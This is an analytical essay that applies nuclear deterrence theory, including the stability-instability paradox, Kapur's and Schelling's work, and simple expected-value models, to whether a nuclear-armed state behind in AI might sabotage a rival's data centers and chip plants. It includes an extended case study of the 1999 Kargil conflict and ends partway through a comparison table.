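# The stability-instability paradox and nuclear cover for sabotage of AI infrastructure

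## What is the stability-instability paradox, and how could it apply to AI?

In nuclear deterrence theory, the stability-instability paradox is the claim that when two hostile states know that each can destroy the other in a nuclear war, all-out war between them becomes less likely but smaller conflicts become more likely. Strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Analysts have since applied it to India and Pakistan, Russia and NATO, North Korea, and the rivalry between the United States and China. It may also apply to artificial intelligence (AI). A nuclear power that had fallen behind a rival in AI might attack the data centers and chip factories on which the rival's lead depends, counting on its own nuclear arsenal to deter a large response.

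### Mutual vulnerability and second-strike capability

The stability in the paradox comes from mutual vulnerability, which means that each side can destroy the other even if the other attacks first. The Japanese defense analyst Masahiro Kurita points out in *Revisiting Strategic Stability* that this vulnerability refers to the two societies, not their nuclear forces. The forces must be hard to destroy, so that enough warheads survive a surprise attack for the victim to launch a devastating strike in return. Strategists call this ability second-strike capability.

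Suppose a state keeps all its nuclear bombers on ten airfields, and its enemy can hit all ten within an hour. The bombers deter very little, because the enemy has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. The owner knows this, so it has a strong reason to launch at the first alarm. If the same warheads were on submarines that the enemy could not find, neither side would gain anything by rushing to launch.

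The early Cold War resembled the case of the airfields. In the 1950s American planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack would catch their bombers on the ground. As Kurita recounts, they planned, for the time being, to strike at the first sign that Moscow was preparing to attack, and the Soviet Union developed its own preemptive doctrine in the 1960s. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape deterrence theory, wrote in those years that perhaps the main incentive to start a total war was "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence was "not automatic". A state had to build forces that could survive an attack, which was slow and expensive.

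Washington and Moscow eventually built forces that could retaliate after a first strike, and they grudgingly, though never completely, accepted that each was safer if the other could retaliate too. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's thought, describes this idea as arguably the intellectual basis of the 1972 treaty that restricted defenses against ballistic missiles. Defenses that could stop a weakened retaliatory strike would have made a first strike tempting again.

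All this removes only one cause of war, a government striking in panic because it thinks it is about to be struck. It does nothing to stop a government that is willing to use modest force to get something from its rival.

### The paradox in Snyder and Jervis

In 1954, the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart thought that to the extent that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it made limited war through "widespread local aggression" more likely. Scholars usually cite a passage from a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder on the balance of power and the nuclear balance of terror. Snyder wrote that the more stable the balance of terror was, the less stable the overall balance would be at lower levels of violence. He reasoned that if neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and both knew it, they would be "less inhibited about initiating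 conventional war, and about the limited use of nuclear weapons".

Snyder was more tentative about the paradox than his reputation suggests. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, notes that Snyder presented the idea as a point "often made in the strategic literature" and then added, "but one could argue precisely the opposite."

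Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, stated the idea in its most general form in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). To the extent that the military balance rules out total nuclear war, he wrote, "it will become less stable at lower levels of violence". Snyder was writing about Europe, where a strong Soviet army faced a weaker West. Jervis's wording isn't tied to any country or kind of force, so it can easily be applied to places and weapons that neither man was writing about.

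Western Europe is still the clearest example. In 1955, according to figures in Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, while the Soviet Union had 28 to 30 in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in its own western territory. The United States made up the difference with the doctrine of Massive Retaliation, which the Eisenhower administration announced in 1954 and under which a Soviet invasion could bring a nuclear attack on the Soviet homeland. This threat was believable while the Soviet Union had little ability to hit American cities. Once it could hit them, carrying out the threat meant national suicide, and it was hard to imagine an American president accepting that for the sake of France or West Germany. A more stable nuclear standoff therefore seemed to give the Soviet army more freedom to act.

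Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, used this argument when he threatened action against Berlin between 1958 and 1962. The United States responded by making escalation harder to avoid. It stationed troops and short-range nuclear weapons in Europe so that an invasion would involve American forces, including nuclear ones, from the start.

The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, perhaps because the American tripwire worked, or perhaps because Moscow never wanted to, a question on which, as Kurita notes, scholars still disagree. Later analysts also doubted that the Soviet advantage in conventional forces had been as large as was assumed. The example therefore illustrates the logic of the paradox but is poor evidence that states follow it. The superpowers' actual conduct is better evidence. They avoided fighting each other directly and competed through proxy wars and a succession of crises,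 which Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, takes as the paradox at work. He also observes that China and the Soviet Union fought border clashes soon after both had shown nuclear capabilities, as did India and Pakistan, whose 1999 fight at Kargil in Kashmir is the case scholars cite most often.

Jervis later qualified the paradox in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. He conceded that it seems obvious that neither side can credibly threaten all-out war over a limited provocation under a stable nuclear balance. But this would be accurate only if levels of violence were "hermetically sealed off from each other", and they are not. Once shooting starts, nobody can be sure where it will stop, so every limited fight carries some chance of ending in a nuclear war that neither government chose. Schelling called the deliberate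 use of that chance "the threat that leaves something to chance". Jervis's example was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which convinced President Kennedy that he could not let the situation go on. The risk of escalation restrains the victim of a limited attack from hitting back hard, but the attacker also runs this risk by striking first.

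Scholars disagree about how far the paradox applies today. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, conclude that the United States and China are more likely to fight a limited conventional war in East Asian waters than the Cold War rivals were to fight on land in Europe, and that such a war might escalate to limited nuclear use. *The Geography of a U.S.-China War*, also by Hiim and Tunsjø, attributes the greater likelihood of war partly to the strategic value of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chip production is also located. Contributors to E-International Relations, however, call the concept "potentially misleading" as an explanation of the risks of Russia's war in Ukraine.

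### AI infrastructure as a target

AI infrastructure means data centers, their power and cooling, and the factories and suppliers that provide their chips. Companies train and run the most capable AI models in data centers that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A large site can draw as much electricity as a city, and the chips overheat quickly if the cooling fails. Very few factories can make these chips, and those factories depend on a few equipment makers, including the Dutch firm ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

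AI infrastructure includes targets that have little in common. Electrical transformers and cooling plants stand outdoors behind commercial fences. A chip factory takes years to build and equip. An intruder in a data center's software might spoil months of work without causing any damage visible to satellites. Private companies own most of this infrastructure, at least in the United States, so engineers rather than soldiers would probably be the first to notice an attack.

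A lagging state, one that is behind a rival in frontier AI, might want to do such damage if it believes the gap matters. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy at West Point, has described what such a state might fear. The first country to build superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, might be able to override cyber defenses and disable enemy command systems. The institute cites a forecast that compares this advantage to that of the Spanish over the Aztecs. Faster science and economic growth could also shift the distribution of power more gradually.

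Another fear is that a rival's AI could sift sensor data well enough to locate missile submarines and track mobile launchers. That would end second-strike capability, and with it the mutual vulnerability on which nuclear deterrence depends. A government that expected this would have a reason to act while its arsenal still protected it. The institute doubts that AI would have this effect, because it would also help states hide their weapons. The institute adds that transformative technologies such as electricity took decades to spread, and that no one may be able to tell when a rival has crossed the decisive threshold. The Soviet Union's first atomic test left radioactive traces that aircraft could collect, but a new AI model leaves nothing comparable. Poor information could, however, lead a lagging state to overestimate the gap and act on that belief.

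In the sabotage question, AI is both the target and the reason for the attack, and the means could be old-fashioned, such as malware, arson or a cut cable. The better-known debate over AI-enabled weapons is about what happens when armed forces use AI in targeting, early warning or nuclear command. Most of the Modern War Institute's analysis is about that debate. It points out that the American nuclear command system consists of more than 250 separate systems, and that an enemy could feed false data to any AI working inside it. The institute still thinks Cold War ideas, including the stability-instability paradox, are useful for thinking about AI if people apply them with discernment.

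### The hypothesis and what it requires

A nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI has roughly three options. It can make nuclear threats and demand that its rival stop, slow down or share. It can quietly sabotage the rival's infrastructure without mentioning its arsenal. Or it can do neither and spend more, buy or steal technology, bargain for limits, or accept being behind. Nuclear cover is the protection an attacker gets when its arsenal deters the victim from responding with full force to a limited attack. The hypothesis is that this cover makes quiet sabotage the attractive option.

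The reasoning runs parallel to the European case. A threat to start a nuclear war over a data center has the same weakness as Massive Retaliation, because carrying it out would be suicidal and the rival knows it. Sabotage requires no such threat. The attacker wrecks a substation, denies everything, and leaves the victim to decide whether a substation is worth a war with a nuclear power. (Some strategists would make a deterrent out of the same prospect, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.)

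Nuclear cover is easily confused with secrecy, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let V be the value to the lagging state of the delay it causes, p the probability that the victim identifies the attacker confidently enough to act, and R the cost of the victim's response. Leaving aside the cost of the operation itself, sabotage is worth considering only if

V > p × R.

Deniability lowers the chance that an attacker is identified, while a nuclear arsenal, if it has any effect, reduces the retaliation the attacker faces once identified. An attacker who could hide perfectly would have no use for nuclear cover, so a successful anonymous attack by a nuclear power is little evidence for or against the idea that nuclear weapons protect saboteurs. The informative cases are those in which the victim knew who was responsible, could have hit back much harder, and held off for fear of escalation.

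Three things must be true for the hypothesis to hold, and the failure of any one is enough to sink it.

An attacker has nuclear cover only if its arsenal limits the victim's response. Restraint does not count if the victim would have held back anyway because the damage was small or the evidence thin. Kurita argues that an attacker can hardly deter a proportionate reply, since it does not want a nuclear war either. On that view, the victim can always retaliate in kind, with a response of the same type and scale, and the arsenal can deter only a much larger one. Theorists disagree about why the arsenal has this effect. Kapur maintains that in South Asia the danger of nuclear escalation, not its remoteness, has sheltered the weaker side.

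Sabotage must delay the leading state long enough to be useful to the lagging one. The classic Cold War cases provide little guidance on this because they concern territory, and an army that seizes a town can stay in it, whereas the owner of a wrecked data center can rebuild, move its work elsewhere and post more guards. How much delay is enough depends on how far behind the lagging state is and what it would do with the time. A month would matter little to a state that is two years behind, but it could matter a great deal to one that trails by six weeks and believes the race is nearly over.

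The lagging state must also prefer sabotage to its other options, so V − pR must exceed whatever it expects to gain from threats or patience. Whether it does probably differs by country. Russia has a small AI sector and would have few data centers to lose to in-kind retaliation, though a rival could damage plenty of other things there. China and the United States would each put a great deal of their own infrastructure at risk. If the United States fell behind, it could also use allies and export controls to slow a rival without damaging anything. Kurita observes that in nearly all the rivalries to which analysts now apply the paradox, the state that wants to change the status quo is clearly weaker in conventional forces. He names the recent contest between the United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake in AI, as the sole exception.

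## How could a nuclear arsenal shield sabotage?

An arsenal could protect a saboteur in two ways, and which one is available to a lagging state depends on whether its conventional forces are stronger or weaker than its rival's. In Snyder and Jervis's account, nuclear war is so unlikely that neither side needs to fear it in a small fight. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argued in 2005 that the weaker side dares to attack because nuclear war is likely enough to frighten the stronger one.

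Writers on South Asia had been using "stability-instability paradox" for both explanations. Kapur quotes Šumit Ganguly, who attributed the effect to a "fear of nuclear escalation", and Kenneth Waltz, who attributed it to the "impossibility of fighting at high levels". These can't both be the cause, because nobody fears escalation if it is impossible, and a victim who doesn't fear it has no reason to hold back.

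### When nuclear war seems remote

In the Snyder-Jervis mechanism, when both sides could retaliate after a nuclear attack, each expects the other to use its nuclear missiles only if its survival is at stake. Losing a border district or a factory does not threaten a state's survival, so the side with better conventional forces can expect to win small wars over such things. Snyder wrote in 1961, in a passage Krepon quotes, that the Soviet Union had "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity".

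This version suits a lagging state with strong conventional forces. If the United States fell behind a nuclear-armed rival, it could sabotage or bomb a chip plant and rely on its air force and navy to contain the retaliation. Its nuclear arsenal would only have to deter a nuclear response. This approach would work least well near China's coast, where the American conventional advantage is smallest.

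A conventionally weak state would be in trouble under the same conditions, because if both governments are sure that nuclear war won't happen, its victim can retaliate with everything short of nuclear weapons. This is Kapur's main objection to the usual explanation of the fighting in South Asia. By his figures from the early 2000s, India had about twice as many combat aircraft as Pakistan and 1.7 times as many main battle tanks. Pakistan might hold its own for the first few weeks of a war, but roughly six weeks into a crisis India could field about 28 divisions against Pakistan's 21, and over several months it could win decisively. A Pakistani government that thought nuclear escalation very unlikely would have had good reason to leave India alone.

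### When nuclear war seems possible

Kapur defines strategic stability as a low perceived probability, among decision-makers, that a conventional war would turn nuclear. In his account of South Asia, a limited attack, by guerrillas or by troops who went only a short way over the line, was unlikely to lead directly to nuclear use. A full-scale war, which he defines as one that threatens the loser with catastrophic defeat, might well do so. Pakistan could therefore attack on a small scale, and India had to choose between restraint and a war that could end in a nuclear exchange.

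The danger of nuclear war helps the weaker side only "up to a point", in Kapur's words. If even a raid were likely to cause nuclear war, nobody would risk one. He adds that the prospect of nuclear war alarms other governments, which may step in and obtain better terms for the weaker side than it could win alone. A saboteur would struggle to benefit from this, because a state that denies an attack can't easily ask for mediation over it.

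| | Nuclear escalation looks very unlikely | Nuclear escalation looks possible if the fight grows |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging state is conventionally stronger | Freer to attack, because it can win a limited fight | More cautious, because winning could set off nuclear war |
| Lagging state is conventionally weaker | Exposed to heavy retaliation | Sheltered, provided the first attack is itself unlikely to set off nuclear war |

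Russia belongs in the bottom row because its conventional forces are much weaker than NATO's. China is harder to place because its forces are strongest around Taiwan and its chip factories but far weaker across the Pacific, where the American data centers are.

Kapur's mechanism applies only partly to data centers. India borders Pakistan and could have cut its main roads and railways. An American government that blamed Russia for a burned-out data center would be unlikely to invade. It might fire missiles at a few facilities, wreck computer networks or seize assets abroad, none of which would threaten Russia with catastrophic defeat. A nuclear arsenal that deters invasion does less to deter these smaller responses. The original case is also in some doubt, because Kapur (2008), in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*, reports that senior Indian officials attributed their restraint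 at Kargil mainly to concern for world opinion.

The two mechanisms call for opposite precautions. In Cold War Europe the United States faced a stronger attacker and tried to make escalation more likely. It stationed troops as a tripwire, planned limited nuclear strikes that would spare most Soviet targets, and built weapons aimed at Soviet nuclear forces. Against a weaker attacker, Kapur recommends arms control and confidence-building measures that make escalation less likely, because the attacker relies on fear of escalation to deter retaliation. A leading AI power that copied the Cold War measures against a weaker rival might make sabotage safer for that rival.

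### Schelling and shared risk

Kapur's version depends on the victim believing that a nuclear war could start even though neither government would choose one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explained how this belief could be reasonable. A threat that one *may* do something terrible is usually weak, he observed, because making it admits that one may also decide not to. The threat is stronger if the final decision is partly out of the threatener's hands. He argued that even cool-headed leaders run an imperfect system for making decisions. War could begin through a false alarm, a panicking officer, a misread signal, or a government that has to decide in a hurry without all the facts or all its advisers.

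Schelling illustrated this with a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This can work because the chance of a crash rises with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to leave the road at sixty, it would never make sense for the driver to reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know that. Schelling described the brink of war similarly, as a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, where the footing is so uneven that nobody knows exactly how likely a fall is. The adversaries are roped together, so if one slips, both fall.

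Schelling wrote that exposing an enemy and oneself to a 1 percent chance of enormous disaster each week is somewhat like inflicting steady damage equal to 1 percent of the disaster every week. A government that would never choose nuclear war may still accept a small chance of it and impose the same chance on its rival.

He also listed "instigation of sabotage in NATO countries", along with the jamming of radar, among Soviet provocations that offered no battlefield for a limited war and were too small to trigger massive retaliation. He thought answering them with similar acts might do little good, and he raised the possibility that the West could deliberately create a small shared risk of general war instead. He added that the Soviet provocations might themselves be an attempt to intimidate by the same means. Shared risk therefore does not automatically favor the attacker, because the victim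 can use it too.

The risk of nuclear escalation tends to favor whichever side has left the other to make the next dangerous move. Schelling called this giving the opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster, and Kapur uses the phrase for what Pakistan did to India. Sabotage suits this tactic because the damage is usually complete before the victim knows what has happened, so any further risk comes from the victim's reply. If the victim strikes back once, moderately, and then stops, any further escalation is up to the attacker.

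Even if a series of attacks went unanswered, the saboteur would learn little about how dangerous they had been. Schelling compared a government that provokes a crisis and escapes war to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and learns almost nothing about the odds of the next.

### How the danger divides between attacker and victim

*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) modifies the standard model of brinkmanship so that using more military force also raises the risk of nuclear war. When added force raises that risk more steeply, the model produces fewer conflicts at high levels of violence and more at low levels. Powell presents this as a formal version of the stability-instability paradox. The result is closer to Kapur's claim than to the idea that a safe nuclear balance frees states to fight, because small conflicts are more common when the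 balance is more dangerous.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, asks when nuclear danger deters a challenger and when it discourages a defender from fighting back. In his model the defender chooses how heavily to arm, the challenger decides whether to grab a disputed asset, and the defender then gives way or fights. A fight can end in a conventional victory or, by accident, in a nuclear exchange. If *w* is the defender's chance of winning conventionally, the defender is willing to fight only when

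w ≥ 1 − αv_D / (c_D + nN_D),

and the prospect of a fight deters the challenger only when

w ≥ αv_C / (c_C + nN_C).

The subscripts stand for defender and challenger. For each side, *v* is the value of the asset, *c* the running cost of fighting and *N* the cost of nuclear war. Accidents turn the fight nuclear at rate *n*, and α scales how quickly fights end conventionally. When *n* rises, the defender needs a better chance of victory before it will fight, but a smaller chance of the defender winning is enough to deter the challenger.

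Deterrence succeeds only if the defender is willing to fight and the challenger would rather back down than face that fight, so the effect of nuclear danger depends on which condition is harder to meet. Schram argues that when neither side cares much about the asset, the obstacle is usually the defender's unwillingness to fight, and extra danger helps the challenger. When both care a great deal, the obstacle is usually the challenger's determination, and extra danger helps the defender. A wrecked substation resembles the low-stakes case, so nuclear danger would shield the saboteur. A training run that both governments expect to settle the AI race is closer to the high-stakes case, so the same danger should make the saboteur hesitate.

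Schram's model covers only non-existential stakes. It therefore doesn't apply when a lagging state believes its survival depends on stopping its rival, which is when the state would be most tempted to use sabotage.

### Why the victim has cover too

A victim with nuclear weapons can reason the same way as the saboteur. After the Kargil fighting, V. P. Malik, who had been India's army chief, told Kapur that if Pakistan could carry out such an operation without setting off a nuclear war, India "could do something similar". He summed up the resulting policy as "All-out conventional war, no. Limited conventional war, yes."

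Kurita's point that an attacker can hardly deter a proportionate reply follows from the same logic. To stop the victim from disabling a data center in return, the saboteur would have to threaten nuclear war over the kind of loss it has just bet nobody would fight a nuclear war over. Each side's arsenal therefore gives it the same cover for limited attacks.

Nuclear cover that protects both sides is useful only to a state with a suitable option for using it. *Conventional options theory*, set out in *Threading the Needle* (2025), deals with threats made during nuclear crises and requires an option that can succeed operationally within the escalation limits the attacker wants to respect. The same test applies to the victim's reply. A victim with good cyber units, or with agents already in place, probably has such an option. A victim with only bombers may have to choose between doing nothing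 and doing something the other side could mistake for the start of a war.

In-kind retaliation also carries risk. Every reply moves both sides further down Schelling's slope, and a longer exchange leaves more time for accidents. In Schram's model, nuclear danger comes from a conflict's duration, so states have a reason to keep any conflict short and decisive. A single sharp reply might be safer than months of tit-for-tat sabotage, if it ended the exchange.

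### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A lagging state is considering sabotage that has a 0.5 chance of success, and success is worth 100 to it. The victim has a 0.6 chance of identifying the attacker. The attacker would lose 200 from unrestricted retaliation or 30 from limited retaliation, and each side would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war.

Without an arsenal the attacker expects to gain 0.5 × 100 = 50 and to lose 0.6 × 200 = 120, so it should leave the rival alone. Suppose now that it has an arsenal and that this holds the victim to limited retaliation. The expected loss falls to 0.6 × 30 = 18, which leaves 32 before any allowance for nuclear war. If *q* is the chance that the whole episode ends in nuclear war, sabotage pays only if

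50 − 18 − 10,000q > 0,

that is, if *q* is below 0.32 percent, or about 1 in 310.

Suppose the victim values heavy retaliation at 40 more than a limited reply, perhaps because it would discourage other attackers, and counts nuclear war as a loss of 10,000. Fear of nuclear war then stops it from retaliating heavily only if it thinks that doing so would raise the risk of nuclear war by more than 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4 percentage points.

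Nuclear cover therefore requires the uneven danger that Kapur described, in which sabotage and a limited reply carry almost no risk of nuclear war but the victim believes the next step up would carry noticeably more. If the risk is very low at every level, as in the Snyder-Jervis version, the victim retaliates heavily and the attacker loses 70. If the risk is already above 0.32 percent for sabotage and a limited reply, the attacker shouldn't begin.

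An attacker can benefit from nuclear cover even if it might fail. Setting nuclear risk aside, the attacker still gains if a victim that has identified the attacker retaliates heavily less than about 31 percent of the time. But no government can tell a 0.2 percent nuclear risk from a 0.5 percent one, and leaders would weigh the same risk differently. McDermott, writing on the psychology of brinkmanship in *International Security*, argues that leaders' tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience affect how chance turns into leverage. An attacker could therefore estimate the odds correctly and still misjudge how the opposing leader would respond.

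Now change only the cost of limited retaliation.

| Cost of limited retaliation | Expected cost to the attacker | Left before nuclear risk | Highest nuclear risk at which sabotage pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 44 | 0.44% |
| 30 | 18 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 60 | 36 | 14 | 0.14% |
| 90 | 54 | −4 | None |

If limited retaliation does the attacker more than about 83 in harm, sabotage leaves it worse off even if its arsenal fully deters unrestricted retaliation and there is no risk of nuclear war. That threshold is well under half the harm from unrestricted retaliation. A victim can therefore make sabotage a losing choice without testing the attacker's nuclear threat, if it can find a limited response that does enough harm.

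## Did nuclear weapons shield Pakistan at Kargil?

In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain ridges on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Indian-held from Pakistani-held Kashmir. India took about ten weeks to get them out. The Indian government soon worked out who the intruders were and had much larger armed forces than Pakistan, but it never sent troops or aircraft across the Line. That makes the fighting around Kargil a better test of nuclear cover than most clashes between nuclear powers. Scholars still disagree about why India held back.

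### The tests and the infiltration

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan tested six later that month. Neither government learned much from the tests that it hadn't already guessed. Kapur judges that both countries had probably been able to assemble weapons at short notice since the late 1980s. In February 1999, Prime Ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan met in Lahore, Pakistan, and promised policies to prevent both nuclear and conventional conflict.

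Pakistani officers had probably crossed the Line of Control before the two men shook hands. The fullest official account of the operation is *From Surprise To Reckoning* (2000), the report of the Kargil Committee, which India's government set up in July 1999 as the fighting ended. The committee's four members, led by the defense analyst K. Subrahmanyam, could read secret Indian papers and question ministers and generals. For Pakistan's side, they relied mostly on captured diaries, prisoners, intercepted messages and Pakistani publications.

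In their reconstruction, small reconnaissance parties crossed the Line of Control in late January or early February and set up bases a short way beyond it. Heavy snow delayed them in March, and avalanches caused casualties. Most of the force followed in late April, moving through gaps between the posts that India manned in winter. Indian helicopters flew over the intruders several times without seeing them. The men wore camouflage and took cover when they heard an engine. The pilots expected infiltrators to be on the move, so they mostly flew along the valleys instead of the ridges.

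Sumit Ganguly says in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* that the force came from four infantry battalions and two companies of commandos. According to Kapur, the troops took a strip 8 to 12 kilometers deep along a front of about 150 kilometers, though the Indian inquiry put the depth at no more than 8 or 9 kilometers. From the heights, they could fire on the road that connects Kashmir to the town of Leh and supplies Indian troops on the disputed Siachen Glacier.

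Pakistan claimed that the fighters were mujahideen, Kashmiri militants acting on their own. The Kargil Committee concluded that Pakistan had sent serving soldiers disguised as militants and concealed which units they belonged to. Musharraf, then army chief, later admitted that regular troops had crossed, but said they did so only after India had begun attacking the militants. Ganguly finds little or no evidence for this claim.

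The intruders apparently planned to reveal themselves in the second half of May, before the Zojila pass opened and India resumed regular patrols. India would then find them already holding the high ground. It would need weeks to bring up troops and acclimatize them, and its first attacks would bring heavy losses. In the meantime, other governments would arrange a ceasefire that left Pakistan behind a new Line of Control. Strategists call this a fait accompli, in which the attacker takes something quickly and leaves the victim to choose between accepting the loss and starting a bigger fight.

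The plan depended on secrecy, but Pakistan lost it about three weeks early. On 3 May, shepherds who occasionally worked for Indian army intelligence spotted the intruders.

### India's counterattack and the Blair House meeting

India at first had little idea what it was facing. An early patrol vanished. A brigade commander then estimated that there were at least 100 intruders, and by mid-May as many as 800. By the end of the month the army thought there were significantly more. As late as 19 May, the general in charge of the sector was unsure how many men he was fighting or who they were. According to the Kargil Committee, the disguise was one reason. Others were poor cooperation among Indian agencies and a two-decade-old belief that nobody would attempt a serious military operation in such terrain.

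The army still moved fast. Two battalions just back from Siachen, and so used to the altitude, were in place by 9 May, and several more brigades and battalions followed within two weeks. Air power took longer. Commanders asked for helicopter gunships on 8 May, but the air force chief warned that using aircraft meant preparing for a Pakistani response, and the cabinet's security committee did not approve their use until 25 May. The first strikes came the next day, and the pilots had orders to stay on the Indian side of the Line. On 31 May Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmed, said in an interview that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territorial integrity.

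Indian infantry made their first assaults in daylight, climbing steep, open slopes toward prepared positions, and early attempts on two important heights, Tololing and Tiger Hill, failed. Pakistani shoulder-fired missiles made air attacks dangerous. India brought up more artillery and increased its infantry in the sector from fewer than 10 battalions in May to more than 50 by late July, according to Kapur. Between 14 and 16 June Indian troops took two critical positions that overlooked the supply route to Siachen, and by 20 June they had regained the area around Batalik. India's eastern fleet had meanwhile joined its western fleet in the North Arabian Sea, where the two could threaten to blockade Karachi.

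Some foreign governments at first supported the ceasefire Pakistan wanted. After Tololing fell and it became clear that India meant to drive out all the intruders, they told Pakistan to withdraw. In late June Anthony Zinni, the American general responsible for the region, went to Pakistan and bluntly told Sharif to end the operation. He also ruled out linking a withdrawal to the wider Kashmir dispute.

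On 4 July Sharif flew to Washington seeking a face-saving way out. President Bill Clinton insisted on an unconditional withdrawal and promised only to take a "personal interest" in the two countries' efforts to settle the Kashmir dispute. The fighting went on for another week. Sharif announced the withdrawal on television on 12 July, still speaking only of mujahideen, and the first group had left its positions by 14 July.

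The Kargil Committee counted 474 Indians killed and 1,109 wounded. It said Pakistan's casualties were heavier, as did South Asian Voices (2024), an online magazine. Combined battle deaths exceeded 1,000, the threshold political scientists conventionally use to class a conflict as a war.

### What Pakistan's planners expected

If Pakistan's arsenal gave it cover, the arsenal should have affected both Pakistan's decision to attack and India's decision to hold back. The best evidence about Pakistan's decision dates from the weeks of the infiltration. On 12 April 1999, before most of the force had crossed, Musharraf said in a speech that the chance of a large-scale conventional war with India was virtually zero but that proxy wars were very likely. The Kargil Committee called the operation "a typical case of salami slicing", the Cold War term for taking pieces of territory so small that the other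 side won't think any of them worth a nuclear war. It also found that many Pakistanis already believed that their nuclear capability had deterred India three times before the 1998 tests.

Kapur interviewed two well-placed Pakistanis who described the same reasoning. Benazir Bhutto, who first became prime minister in the late 1980s, recalled that senior army officers were convinced India "could not resort to conventional war" over the insurgency in Kashmir, because Pakistan had the bomb. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said that Pakistan felt "much less threatened" after the tests, and that India's options for responding at Kargil were limited. Both spoke in 2004, five years after the war. Bhutto was describing an earlier period, and Jilani had an obvious interest in presenting the operation as calculated. But Kapur's account fits the sequence of events. For most of the 1990s,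 when neither country acknowledged its arsenal, Pakistan only armed and trained militants. It sent its own army across the Line of Control only after the tests.

The main objection is that the plan may be older than the tests. Several Pakistani writers date it to the last years of General Zia-ul-Haq's rule in the 1980s, and others say that preparations began in 1997. Indian troops noticed a Pakistani reconnaissance party near Kargil that August. The Kargil Committee accepted that the tests would matter less if the plan came first, but argued that Pakistan was still relying on its bomb because the two countries had deterred each other since 1990. Even a plan from the 1980s could have assumed a Pakistani weapon. Indian intelligence believed that Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for one or two weapons by 1981–82.

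This answers the objection, but if Pakistan had nuclear cover from 1990, the cover alone can't explain why it waited until 1999. The committee says Pakistani troops made no intrusions across the Line in the years after 1990. Several other things had changed by the winter of 1998. Musharraf, whom the committee describes as ambitious and hard-driving, had just become army chief. Indian forces were getting the better of the insurgency, and India had started talks with the United States that might have made it harder for Pakistan to present Kashmir as the likely cause of a nuclear war. The committee suggests that Pakistan's leaders thought their opportunity was closing. Ganguly makes a similar point about the 1990s as a whole. The end of the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan freed fighters and money for Kashmir just as a local uprising broke out there, so it is hard to say how much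 of Pakistan's new boldness came from the bomb.

Pakistan had made similar gambles before it had nuclear weapons. It sent raiders into Kashmir in 1947 and infiltrators in 1965, when its leaders accepted Zulfikar Ali Bhutto's advice that India would not respond across the international border. Both times they misjudged India. Pakistan's army might therefore have gone to Kargil even if neither country had built a bomb. *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella* (Tellis, Fair and Medby 2001), based partly on interviews in both countries the year after the war, lists the wish to exploit the new arsenal as only one of several likely motives. Others were revenge for Pakistan's defeat in 1971, anger over India's occupation of Siachen and its shelling along the Line of Control, and the need to revive the insurgency. Tellis, Fair and Medby doubted that anyone could yet identify the real reasons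 with certainty.

The intruders' supplies suggest that the planners expected a short fight. Many forward posts held food for only two or three days, and toward the end the men were running short of water. Former Indian army chiefs told the Kargil Committee almost unanimously that the operation was unsustainable and made no military sense. It did make sense if the planners expected a few days of counterattacks followed by an internationally imposed ceasefire. India intercepted telephone calls in which Musharraf and his chief of general staff discussed this scenario.

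Pakistan may therefore have counted on its nuclear weapons mainly to alarm Washington and other capitals enough that they would stop the war while Pakistan still held the ridges. Kapur thinks nuclear danger did protect Pakistan from a larger attack, but says Pakistan's expectation of foreign support was based on little more than wishful thinking.

### Why India stayed on its side of the Line

India's restraint put its forces at a disadvantage. Its pilots were more exposed to ground fire because they couldn't cross the Line of Control, and its infantry had to attack uphill, generally above 15,000 feet. India might have fought on better terms elsewhere on the border, and it had at least two strike corps, its large armored attack formations, ready in Punjab. Ganguly considers why India didn't use them. He doubts that world opinion was decisive, because the Indian public was furious, an election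 was approaching, and the government had defied foreign opinion by testing nuclear weapons the year before. He also doubts that American diplomacy was decisive, because the war continued well after the United States tried to stop it. That leaves fear of Pakistan's arsenal, although he concedes that Indian leaders had not conclusively said so in public.

The case that nuclear weapons shielded Pakistan is weakest on world opinion, which senior Indian officials later told Kapur was the main reason India fought only on its own side of the Line of Control. This restraint made Pakistan the clear aggressor, and governments that had favored a ceasefire ended up demanding that Pakistan leave. But the officials may not be reliable, since few governments like to admit that a smaller neighbor deterred them.

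Ganguly has stronger evidence in the contrast with 1965, when Pakistan had no nuclear weapons.

| | 1965 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
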